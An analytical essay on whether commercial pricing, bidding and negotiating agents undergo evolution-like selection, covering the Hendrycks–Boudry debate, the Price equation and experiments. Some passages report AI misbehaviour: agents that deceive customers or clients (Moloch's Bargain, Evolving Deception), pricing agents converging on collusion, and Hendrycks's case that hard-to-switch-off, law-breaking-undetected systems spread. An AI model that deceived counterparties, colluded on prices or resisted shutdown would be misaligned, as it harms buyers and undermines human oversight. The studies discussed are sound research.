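Almost all of the 30 agents documented by Staufer and colleagues run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and only nine let users choose among providers. Their index covers general-purpose products and leaves out specialist pricing software. Researchers call this kind of dependence algorithmic monoculture, an idea Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalized in 2021. According to the summary in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a shared scoring method can look best to each decision-maker separately, but their mistakes then coincide, and society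 can end up worse off than with noisier, independent judgements.

Firms that use different models can still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the two answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere if the employers ranked people independently, compared with about 20% when each employer used a language model picked at random.

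Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, warns that such measurements depend on how researchers define independence and which models and questions they include. For example, some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two strangers taking the same test would also choose the same wrong answer on more than a third of the questions they both missed.

Models that make similar mistakes on tests can still price very differently. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four language-model agents compete as sellers for 200 rounds, all with the same prompt and no way to communicate. Four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit a joint monopoly would have made over the Nash outcome, four Gemini agents captured 72%, and four DeepSeek agents captured 24%. Four GPT agents captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. Lee used each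 vendor's cheapest model with reasoning set to the minimum, so stronger models may behave differently.

The models also reacted differently to rivals. Gemini opened with the highest prices, and once a market had settled, it responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. Claude opened lower and followed its rivals down. A firm that picks a model is therefore also picking how its agent tends to learn, probably without knowing it. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. If sellers copied the top earner, they would all move to DeepSeek and capture far less of the monopoly profit than if they all used Claude.

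Firms also vary how they set up their agents, beyond the choice of model. Bichler and colleagues tested language-model agents in a market with identical goods, where the Nash price is close to cost. Agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and named one price each round could keep prices well above that level when they played each other. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits, and only periodically updated a set of probabilities over possible prices, moved towards the competitive price. An auditor who checked only the prompts and which model each firm used would miss this difference. Firms can also give their agents different goals. The repricing tool BQool lets each seller choose between strategies that favour sales volume and strategies that favour profit per item, so two clients of the same vendor may respond in opposite ways when a rival undercuts them.

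Amazon's own rules may make agents more alike. For each product, Amazon gives one seller's offer the main purchase button, known as the Buy Box. Calzolari and Hanspach mention an estimate that more than 80% of Amazon's transactions involve it. A commentary in The Sling argues that looking only for shared algorithms misses this source of standardization, because sellers with different repricing vendors still compete for the same button.

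### What a successor inherits

A firm can base a new agent on an old one in several ways, which differ in how much of the old agent's behaviour they preserve.

| Method | What the firm needs | What passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The files, or access to the same rented model | Everything except the circumstances |
| Fine-tuning: further training of an existing model | The weights, or a vendor that trains them on request | Most behaviour, with some intended and some accidental changes |
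| Distillation: training a new model on another's answers | Permission to question the old model freely | Behaviour in the situations the firm asked about |
| Imitation of a rival | A view of the rival's prices or offers | Behaviour in the situations that happened to arise |

Suppose a shop wants to copy how an existing agent reacts to price cuts. If it can question the agent, it can describe 10,000 different price cuts and train a new model on the replies. If it can only observe a competitor's agent that faced three price cuts last year, it has three examples to train on.

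Records of model ancestry miss some copying. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if its developers started from another model's weights and then trained, compressed or merged them. By that definition, a distilled model that starts from fresh weights has no parent, however closely it behaves like the model it was distilled from.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), the largest study of ancestry among models, covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers often record which model they started from, so the researchers could draw family trees. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. The researchers treated each model's descriptive labels, such as its licence, languages and task, as its genes, and measured how similar these were among related models.

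Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs, so traits pass from parent to child. But they change often. The licence differed between parent and child in 14.98% of 320,065 recorded cases, and the task differed in 23%. Siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent) were also more like each other than like their parent. This can happen if many children change in the same direction, but not if each child copies its parent with occasional random errors. Suppose a parent model supports German and eight of its ten children drop it. Only 20% of the children match the parent on this trait, but 64% of sibling pairs match each other.

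The changes did have a direction. The researchers could order the 20 most common licences so that 84% of licence changes ran from earlier to later in the list, broadly from restrictive commercial licences to permissive ones. A similar ordering of tasks covered 95% of task changes. Child models also supported fewer languages, usually keeping English, and their documentation was about half as long. Laufer and colleagues hypothesise that market demand and developers' habits cause these trends.

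This sort of directed change can transform a population even if every model has the same number of descendants, as may have happened with the arithmetic agents whose accuracy rose under random copying. But we can't tell from the Hugging Face figures how often this happens among pricing or bidding agents. A model's licence doesn't indicate how an agent reacts when a rival undercuts its price, and most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed models, whose family trees are not public.

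### Pricing, bidding and negotiating agents

Competition among pricing agents comes closest to evolutionary selection. Shops can choose among many vendors, switch from month to month, and watch each other's prices, so they can copy and replace agents quickly. A shop can also test two agents on different products, but rivals may respond to the trial and distort the result.

In search advertising, the company that runs the auction often also supplies the bidding software. Advertisers who use Google's Smart Bidding set different goals and budgets and have different sales data, but the underlying software is Google's. An advertiser can change its target or go back to setting bids by hand, but when Google updates the software, it changes for every advertiser using it. Bids are also normally hidden from competitors, so rivals have little to copy.

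Outsiders can observe even less of what negotiating agents do, because only the two parties see the offers. A firm that wants to copy a rival's negotiator would have to rent from the same vendor, hire the people who wrote its prompts, or bargain against it. Trials are slow if a firm negotiates with each supplier only once a year. A firm also loses more by replacing an experienced agent such as Maersk's if the successor doesn't get the record of earlier rounds.

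## Does deliberate design undo the evolutionary argument?

People write the prompts, pick the models and decide which agents to keep. Critics of the evolutionary comparison think this is a fundamental difference, because natural selection has no designer. Their main target is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which covers every kind of AI system that companies and governments compete to build. Agents that set prices or negotiate with suppliers are a small part of that subject, but firms already copy and drop them.

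### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They will vary because companies, armies and private users want agents suited to different jobs. They will resemble their predecessors, and for him it is enough that a developer copies an old system, customizes it, trains a new one to imitate it or reuses its training data. They will differ in fitness because users will adopt some systems more readily than others.

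So far, his argument supports only the claim that selection occurs. His conclusion also requires selection to be strong, which he expects if AI systems change quickly, come in many varieties and face intense competition. Selection must also favour what he calls selfish traits, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it.

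He gives several reasons why selfish systems would spread. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it does better whenever it can gain from breaking the law undetected. A system that only appears useful may win as many users as one that is actually useful. And a system that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off.

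A repricer connected to a shop's stock records and accounts will probably outlast one that runs in a browser tab, even if the simpler one earns a little more, because removing the connected one would disrupt the shop for a week. The argument that extra options give an agent an advantage is weaker. Suppose one buyer's negotiating agent is allowed to invent a quote from a rival supplier and another buyer's agent is not. The first agent has more options, since it can also choose to be honest, but a supplier who knows that the second cannot lie has a reason to believe its quotes and match them.

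Hendrycks also answers the objection that people choose, rather than nature. Managers in a competitive market mostly choose what keeps them competitive, so he sees little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already happens by natural selection.

### Dogs, airlines and firms

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, and both dogs and wolves meet them. Breeders of many kinds of dog wanted meek, obedient animals, so when a dog attacked people, they killed it or kept it from breeding. Other breeders, who wanted fighting dogs, produced them by the same process. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry writes that "everything depends on the selection pressures and on who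 controls reproduction." He and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a minimal definition to show that selection occurs, then relying on the results of blind selection, which has no intelligent chooser, to conclude that it produces selfishness.

Control of reproduction is also the usual test of domestication. By this test house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. A repricer is more fully domesticated, because it reaches a new shop only when someone installs it. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous, because an army could breed them for lethality.

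Some argue from the example of airlines that competition need not make products worse. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators insist on it, and failures are expensive. The security lapses behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. The comparison fits pricing and negotiation poorly, because airline passengers choose the airline whose risks they bear, while shoppers don't choose the agent that sets their prices and suppliers don't choose the buyer's negotiator. The firm that picks the agent gains from whatever the agent takes from them. Careful breeding could therefore produce agents that obey their owners and treat everyone else harshly.

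Economists had a similar dispute much earlier. In her 1952 article *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm*, Edith Penrose objected to Alchian's analogy. She argued that treating innovations as chance mutations left them unexplained, when the obvious explanation was that people were trying to achieve something. She also pointed out that firms try to change their environment as well as adapt to it. A vendor of pricing agents, for example, can lobby a marketplace to allow faster price updates. Alchian answered that his theory stood without the biology. That answer preserves the prediction that profitable practices spread, but Hendrycks needs the biology to predict selfishness.

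Evolving AI might also be dangerous for reasons other than selfishness. For example, a market could fill up with agents that overreact to every price cut, which would be bad for the sellers without selfishness being the cause. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao take the position that selfishness is not the danger in the title of their 2026 *Philosophy of Science* article, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. Pilgrim and colleagues list the article among the warnings that AI systems may evolve in uncontrolled ways.

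### More and less Darwinian processes

Boudry and Friederich take their framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which places evolving populations in an imaginary space with several dimensions. Populations near one corner are paradigm cases, which the theory of natural selection explains well. Marginal cases meet the minimal conditions but behave differently. Slime molds, for example, are marginal because they have no clear divide between generations. Boudry and Friederich add the route of inheritance and the role of intelligent direction, and they consider intelligent direction the most important difference.

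| Dimension | Paradigm case | Pricing and negotiating agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of copying | High, with occasional small errors | Exact within a firm, loose between firms |
| Fitness landscape | Smooth: small changes have small effects | Often rugged: one line of a prompt can change results a lot |
| Source of success | The individual's own features | Partly the agent, partly the shop's brand or the vendor's sales team |
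| Reproductive specialization | Separate germ cells | Firms copy the configuration and often leave behind what the agent learned in use |
| Route of inheritance | From parents | Also from rivals |
| Direction | None | People write the changes and choose what to keep |

Ruggedness could lead selection to favour agents whose prompts tolerate editing over agents that earn the most. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, describes a similar biological effect called survival of the flattest. A type with very high fitness can lose to a less fit one if most of its mutant offspring do badly, and experiments with viruses have confirmed this. Suppose one prompt earns 12 but depends on exact wording, so that edited copies earn 6, while another earns 10 however people edit it. If every firm that copies a prompt also edits it, the second prompt's descendants will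 outnumber the first's.

Boudry and Friederich think intelligence guides both variation, when engineers make changes they expect to help, and selection, when people decide what to keep. They consider guided selection more important, because an informed chooser would still determine what spreads even if changes were random.

### The exchange in PNAS

In spring 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They think AI can evolve even though people design it. Their abstract distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI systems, unlike organisms,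 will be able to pass on traits they acquired in use and to improve by design instead of waiting for chance to produce useful mutations. Steels found the potential speed of this evolution alarming.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry treats the breeder scenario as another name for domestication and answers the three scientists' objections to his paper with Friederich. One objection is that anyone can copy and modify openly available AI, so many users and competitors shape what succeeds, which looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that domestication usually worked this way. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without thinking about it, and their varied aims pulled breeds in different directions.

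That reply works for dogs, but sellers on one marketplace have much more similar aims. They all want good margins and, on Amazon, the main purchase button. A thousand breeders who want the same thing will push the population in the same direction without coordinating. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for something similar, in which keepers change a breed by favouring their best animals, with no plan for the breed.

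Another objection is that selection happens at several stages. A company may select for docile AI, while platforms and users later select for engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry grants this, but says the harm then comes from human aims such as profit, as it does with cigarettes. That may be right about moral blame, but it doesn't help predict what pricing agents will be like, because a vendor's intentions might explain little if its clients keep only the agents that suit them.

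Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied (*Reply to Boudry*, 2026) that breeding can go wrong even when people control it. They argued that as AI systems grow more complex, evaluation will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that testers see what a system does but not why. Testers will therefore miss rare failures. Suppose a negotiating agent accepts an absurd price once in every 10,000 deals. A team that runs 1,000 practice deals has about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. To have a 95% chance, it would need to run about 30,000.

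Müller and colleagues also say that a trade-off between usefulness and control makes this worse. In Normann and colleagues' pricing experiment, for example, pairs of firms that both used the algorithm charged more when they could not overrule it. If real markets worked that way, firms that stopped supervising their agents would earn more, and others might copy them.

In his later essay *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that evaluation will probably be phenotypic, but notes that breeders worked this way for millennia before anyone understood genes. He and Friederich had already mentioned the drawback that new potato varieties sometimes turned out poisonous. Boudry seems right that selecting on outward traits is still deliberate selection. But a fault that tests miss also escapes market selection until it affects which agents firms keep. Rare failures therefore show that deliberate design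 has gaps, but not that evolution will fill them.

Boudry is less convincing when he argues that language models can't be deceptive in the biological sense because their spread doesn't depend on fooling anyone. A firm may renew a negotiating agent because of the savings it reports, and if bluffing suppliers raises those savings, the bluffing agent spreads. Everyone in the exchange agrees that AI systems copying themselves without human control would be dangerous, but commercial agents spread because firms choose to install them.

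### The Price equation

Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, to show that Darwin's reasoning does not depend on genes. It applies to any population whose members leave successors, and it splits a change in the population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect copying. Let z be the trait, let w be the number of copies an agent leaves, and let w̄ be the average of w. Let Δz be the difference between an agent's successors and the agent itself. Then

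change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + average of (w × Δz) / w̄

The first term is the selection term. Its covariance, Cov, is positive when agents with a high z leave more copies than agents with a low z. The second, the transmission term, measures how much the trait changes in copying, counting each agent once for every copy it leaves. Harris calls this the mutation term and derives the equation by working out what the average would be if every copy were perfect, then adding the change due to copying.

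Suppose z is a negotiating agent's concession rate, the share of the remaining gap between the two sides that it gives up each round. Four agents have rates of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. By the end of the year, firms have dropped one, kept two and made two copies of the fourth. Engineers then lower every copy's rate by 0.1 to make it tougher.

| Agent | Concession rate | Copies left | Rate of each copy before editing | Rate of each copy after editing |
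|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | – | – |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.30 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The covariance is the average of w × z, which is (0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8)/4 = 0.35, minus the product of the two averages, 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. So selection raises the mean by 0.05. The transmission term lowers it by 0.1, for a net change of −0.05. Firms kept and copied the agents that conceded more, perhaps because they closed more deals, but someone who saw only the averages, 0.30 one year and 0.25 the next, might conclude that the market rewards toughness.

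Boudry and Friederich see intelligence at work in two places, and these appear in different terms of the equation. When engineers deliberately edit copies, the effect appears in the transmission term. When a manager deliberately renews one agent and drops another, the effect appears in the selection term, just as a bankruptcy would. A large transmission term would therefore support the view that design drives the change. The equation can't show whether selection is blind, because it doesn't include the reasons some agents leave more copies. To find out, we'd have to know what the managers based their choices on.

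In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version of the conditions, based on Godfrey-Smith's. One of them is that copying retains variation "without developmental bias", which roughly means that copying doesn't push the trait in a consistent direction. Engineers who lower the trait by 0.1 in every copy violate this condition. Hendrycks presents the conditions as sufficient for evolution by natural selection, so selection can still act when one is violated, but the trait can then move in the opposite direction from the one selection favours.

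Selection also slows as it reduces the differences between agents, as Fisher's theorem implies. In the example, each extra 0.1 of concession rate goes with an extra half a copy. If that stays true the following year, selection will raise the average by a little less than 0.04 instead of 0.05, because the new agents are more alike. If every firm used the same agent with the same settings, selection could not change the rate, but engineers could still lower it by 0.1 a year until it reached zero.

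Harris studies an extreme case in which AI systems design their own successors and people control only how much computing power each design receives. Some firms have taken a small step in this direction by letting language models help rewrite their agents' prompts. In Harris's model, average fitness can fall indefinitely, because nothing guarantees that a successful system designs successful successors. Harris proves that fitness will approach the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of exact copies. Firms that keep a working version of an agent in reserve come close to meeting the second condition. That condition fails when vendors withdraw old models on a schedule, so the proof no longer applies.

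### What data would separate the two

To calculate the two terms for a real market, researchers would need to give every agent the same test, such as a negotiation with a simulated supplier, and record its concession rate. They would also need to know which agents firms kept, dropped and copied over the next year, and which agent each new one came from. Finally, they would have to test each new agent on the day it was installed, before experience changed it. Nobody appears to have published such records for commercial agents.

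In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter responding to *Evolvable AI*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records covering items including prompts, memory, tool libraries, merged models and deployment settings. The records are meant to help regulators judge when a system has become able to evolve, but they would also help researchers by showing which agents descend from which. Researchers would still have to run the tests, since they can't determine an agent's concession rate from its prompt.

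Even with complete records, the selection term in the four-agent example could easily be luck. If firms had copied agents at random, the average would still have moved up or down by about 0.05 in a typical year. With 400 agents, random copying would typically move it by only 0.005, so a rise of 0.05 would be strong evidence that firms favoured agents that conceded more, or some trait that went along with conceding. An experiment can estimate the transmission term directly by copying agents at random, as Pilgrim and colleagues did in the control group of their simulated market.

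The split between selection and transmission also depends on which agents count as part of the population. Suppose engineers start with an agent whose rate is 0.4, write ten new prompts with rates around 0.4, test them, and deploy the best, which has a rate of 0.3. If researchers count only deployed agents, the drop of 0.1 counts as transmission and looks like design. If they also count the ten drafts, the drop comes from selection among the drafts, and the engineers may not have known that a lower rate would help. So researchers who look only at deployed agents will tend to overestimate how much the engineers foresaw. Agents written from scratch have no parent, so researchers would have to count their effect separately.

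### Where foresight runs out

Boudry and Friederich concede that engineers' foresight has limits. Aircraft designers can rely on aerodynamics, but people who build deep learning systems often can't anticipate what their systems will do. Boudry and Friederich compare this to plant breeding, in which researchers still use radiation to cause random mutations and see which plants turn out well. They insist this isn't blind selection, because a person decides which plants to keep. That's true, but a manager who keeps whichever agent earns the most hasn't chosen the disposition that produced the earnings, and may not know what it is.

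Suppose four agents all have a concession rate of 0.3. Engineers reword the agents' prompts in the hope of better results but can't predict the effect, and two of the new versions come out at 0.2 and two at 0.4. The average is still 0.3, so the transmission term in the Price equation is zero. If firms then keep and copy these agents as in the table, but don't edit them again, the average rises by 0.05. Selection accounts for all of that rise, even though engineers edited every agent.

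The effects of some traits can be predicted almost perfectly. A seller who enters a minimum price of $26 knows that the agent won't charge $25. It's much harder to know how quickly the agent should match a rival's price cut, because the best answer depends on how rival agents respond, and their owners keep changing them too. An engineer can simulate the market first, but the simulated rivals will behave as the engineer guesses they will. With language models, the engineer also has to guess how the model will respond to the prompt, and may have to guess again after the next update.

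Trial and error can replace foresight only if results arrive quickly, as they do for a retailer with many product lines or an advertiser in a steady stream of auctions. A manufacturer whose agent bargains with each supplier only once a year gets too few results to learn which disposition is profitable, and its engineers can't predict it either. The engineers' habits and the vendor's default settings then probably determine how the agents bargain, so the transmission term could be large even without foresight.

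## Has selection by markets changed AI agents in experiments?

Outsiders cannot see which commercial agents firms drop and copy, but researchers can build a small market and record this themselves. The arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues is the cleanest example. They ran two markets in which agents could go bankrupt, in addition to the control group, which used random copying.

### Two markets for arithmetic

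Each run began with 20 agents, all built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, all 20 answered the same question, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other it paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produced and nothing for errors. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers removed it, picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and had Claude rewrite that survivor's prompt for a new agent. They asked Claude to vary the prompt but didn't mention profit, accuracy or length.

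At first, the average agent lost money under these rules. When errors were fined, an agent gained 100 for a right answer and lost 400 overall for a wrong one, so it had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The average agent started at 37%. When tokens were charged for, the average agent started at 309 tokens per answer. At that rate it lost 209 units a round and would go bankrupt in five rounds.

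| Average of ten runs | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of the final population | 47% | 93% | 32% |

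The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned how the market paid them, so they could not adapt, and every change in the table came from replacement and rewriting. The control separates the effects of these two. Its rise in accuracy was not statistically significant, and both markets differed significantly from it in final accuracy. Token use also changed significantly in both markets between the first round and the last, but the final 443 tokens in the market with fines were not significantly above the control's 383. Selection therefore accounts for three of the four changes, and rewriting alone might explain the longer answers in the market with fines.

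The comparison probably understates selection's effect on accuracy. Rewriting had much less opportunity to raise accuracy in the market with fines, which replaced only about 19 agents per run, compared with about 50 in the control.

Every new prompt descended from an older one, so the researchers could trace each agent back to one of the 20 founders. Random copying also eliminates some founders' lines, because a line can't come back once all its members are removed. But the market with fines lost more lines than the control, even though it replaced far fewer agents. In eight of the ten runs with charged tokens, the whole final population descended from one founder, which never happened in the control.

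Nobody had written the surviving prompts with the market in mind, but agents that had paid fines ended up with instructions like "Double-check your calculations", while agents that had paid for tokens ended up with "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

Selection in this experiment spread a fixed style of working, not a disposition to learn, because the agents forgot everything between rounds and so could not turn experience into changed behaviour. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that the setting bears little resemblance to a real market. Their agents don't trade, communicate or set prices, and the researchers liken the design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. They used one model and one kind of task, and adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot. They fairly describe the experiment as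 a demonstration that selection can happen under simple conditions.

### Correlated traits

The collapse in accuracy is the most interesting result, because the market that caused it did not select for accuracy. Answer length and accuracy are correlated traits, meaning they change together under selection because they share a cause. Language models do arithmetic better when they write out their working, which also makes their answers longer. A market that removes agents with long answers therefore lowers accuracy too.

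The link was almost as strong in the control (a correlation of 0.78) as in the two markets, so selection didn't create it. The link comes from the model, and a vendor's update could strengthen or weaken it without anyone in the market noticing.

In 1983, the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a method for measuring selection on traits that vary together. Selection on one trait also changes the other, by an amount that depends on how closely the two are linked. Suppose a shop's pricing agents differ in how much they write before each decision, and each extra 100 tokens goes with reading ten more days of price history. If the shop drops the agents that cost most to run, and average use falls from 400 tokens to 200, the average agent will read about 20 fewer days of history. In trying to save on computing, the shop has also shortened its agents' memory of their rivals, which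 is part of their learning disposition.

Such a prediction holds only as long as the relationship does. In the arithmetic experiment, accuracy fell 27 points as answers got 149 tokens shorter, but rose 57 points as answers got 131 tokens longer. This is probably because fines acted directly on accuracy, and so favoured prompts that used their tokens well.

Most firms pay for tokens, so Pilgrim and colleagues expect pressure towards short answers to be common. This pressure should do the most damage where nobody checks the work. A customer will notice a wrong sum, but a kettle seller can't easily tell that a price of $29 would have earned more than $28.

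### A market in which agents pay each other

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built something closer to an economy, in which a group of language-model agents works on a task one step at a time. At each step, the agents that judge they can help bid for the right to act. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and collects any reward the step produces. An agent can therefore earn money by leaving the task in a state that others will pay to continue from. Agents also pay rent, and the researchers delete those whose wealth falls below zero. They base new agents on the prompts of wealthy ones.

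In the best run, agents built on a small Llama model went from 15.9% to 57.0% correct on a set of mathematics problems. The average across runs was 43.9%, which is lower than the 51.9% that a single copy of the same model scores without the limits the researchers had put on each agent.

Agents in this system are replaced according to their earnings, though some of the improvement probably comes from design, because a language model also writes corrected versions of the prompts that failed. The market is also internal to one system, so it resembles a firm allocating work among its staff more than rival firms competing for customers. Agents also can't learn to adjust their bids in response to rivals. A newcomer's bid is set just above the highest competing bid the first time the newcomer is eligible to act, which guarantees it one trial, and the bid never changes afterwards.

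### An earlier experiment without a control

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) applied selection to language-model agents almost two years before the arithmetic study. Twelve agents played a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient receives double that amount. No agent met the same partner twice, but a donor could see what its partner had recently given to someone else. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models.

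Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous and much richer on average. GPT-4o agents gave less and less, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents improved little. Initial generosity seemed to matter a lot. The three Claude runs that succeeded began with average gifts of 50% to 54% of the donor's resources, while the two that failed began at 44% and 47%.

These agents did have rules for responding to others, and the rules changed. One first-generation Claude strategy opened with a gift of 40% and then gave the average of the recent gifts it could see. One from the tenth generation opened with 62%, put most weight on its partner's last gift, and gave less to partners who had given under 24%. Such a rule is much closer to a learning disposition than a habit of showing one's working is, although it governs how an agent reacts to a stranger's record rather than how it learns over time.

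It is hard to tell why the rules changed. Vallinder and Hughes found that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The models could have been pushing donations up or down each time they wrote a new strategy, regardless of which agents survived. The agents also knew that only the richer half would go on, so they could plan for it. Pilgrim and colleagues' design removes both problems, but they didn't rerun the giving game. It is still unclear how much of the Claude agents' generosity came from selection.

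### Agents tuned towards success

A firm can also keep the agent it has and tune it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for products listed on Amazon. Each model wrote two pitches per product, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model further on the winning pitch. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. Another model checked new pitches for claims that the product description didn't support.

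| Model and method | Wins against the untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches only | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen, with text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches only | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama, with text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |

Llama's gains carried over to people, who preferred the pitches of the version trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The evidence on deception is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. El and Zou report a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% rise is also only from about 23 deceptive pitches in 1,024 to about 27. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% in relative terms while its sales hardly improved, so the increase doesn't look like a side effect of selling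 more.

The same training on social media posts had a larger effect on Qwen, raising disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8% of its posts, and the opposite effect on Llama, lowering it from 7.8% to 5.5%. When the researchers replaced the simulated audience with one described only by age, income and similar facts, misrepresentation in sales and populism in election messages still rose on average, but disinformation in election messages didn't.

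Whether El and Zou's training counts as selection depends on how one defines the population. The simulated customers chose between variants, but these were two drafts by the same model. Agents did not compete with each other for survival, and training changed how each model wrote without giving it a new way of reacting to events. The setting resembles an advertising test, except that the customers never receive the product, so they can't return a phone case that turns out not to be silicone.

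*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies bidders that rewrite their own instructions. In each of 50 scenarios, two language-model bidders try to win a contract from a client, played by GPT-4o, which sees only the bidders' statements. In one scenario, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000, but one bidder needs 21 days and the other at least $6,500. Afterwards, a bidder learns whether it won, reflects on why, and writes itself a new strategy.

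Across six models, win rates were between 0% and 12% before the rewrite and between 20% and 56% after it. The share of a bidder's turns that contained a false claim rose for every model, whether or not the instructions permitted deception. When GPT-5 had no explicit permission to deceive, its win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained a false claim rose from 64% to 78%.

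The experiment's design limits what we can conclude from these numbers. Before the rewrite, the two Qwen bidders won 12% and 2% of the contracts, so the client apparently turned both down most of the time. A bidder could then win far more often just by promising whatever the client had asked for, without getting any better at beating its rival. In the website example, neither bidder could truthfully meet the client's terms, and the client never found out who had lied, whereas a real supplier that misses a 14-day deadline tends to lose the next contract.

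Ying and colleagues also call deception evolutionarily stable, but their experiment doesn't test that. They didn't check whether a rare honest bidder could spread among deceptive ones. Each bidder rewrote its instructions once and no agents were replaced, so this was individual adaptation.

The bidders learned through a reflection step, which the researchers wrote in three versions. One left the bidder free to draw its own lessons, another advised honesty, and the third encouraged deception. On a smaller set of ten scenarios, Gemini won every contract after advice to be honest, though bidders given that advice still made false claims in roughly 40% of their turns. Strategies written under the deceptive version carried over better to new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won all of those, compared with 67% for Qwen under the honest version. The experiment effectively compared three learning dispositions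 by their earnings, but it didn't let the more successful version spread.

### Tuning how a seller reacts to prices

Pricing agents can also improve when their prompts are rewritten, and in one experiment the rewriting changed how they learn. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), two sellers running on GPT-5.2 set prices for 30 periods in each of four simulated markets. Each saw its own costs, sales and profits, but only its rival's prices. After all four markets, another language model read both sellers' records and rewrote their shared page of strategic advice. Tian repeated this three times.

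The sellers already charged prices above the competitive level before any rewriting, and their total profit didn't change significantly. But each seller's profit moved closer to what it would earn under a joint monopoly. The change from the start to the third rewrite had a p-value of 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for testing three rounds. Prices were also steadier, and the pattern carried over to four markets that hadn't been used for the rewriting.

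The text of the advice is better evidence than the profits. It started blank and came to cover how fast a seller should react, to whom, and on how much evidence. By the end, it included instructions to think in terms of distance from the rival's price instead of the seller's own best past price, and to avoid matching the rival's price exactly. The second version included instructions to raise the price when competitors' prices drifted up, and to wait for a second bad period before concluding that anything had changed.

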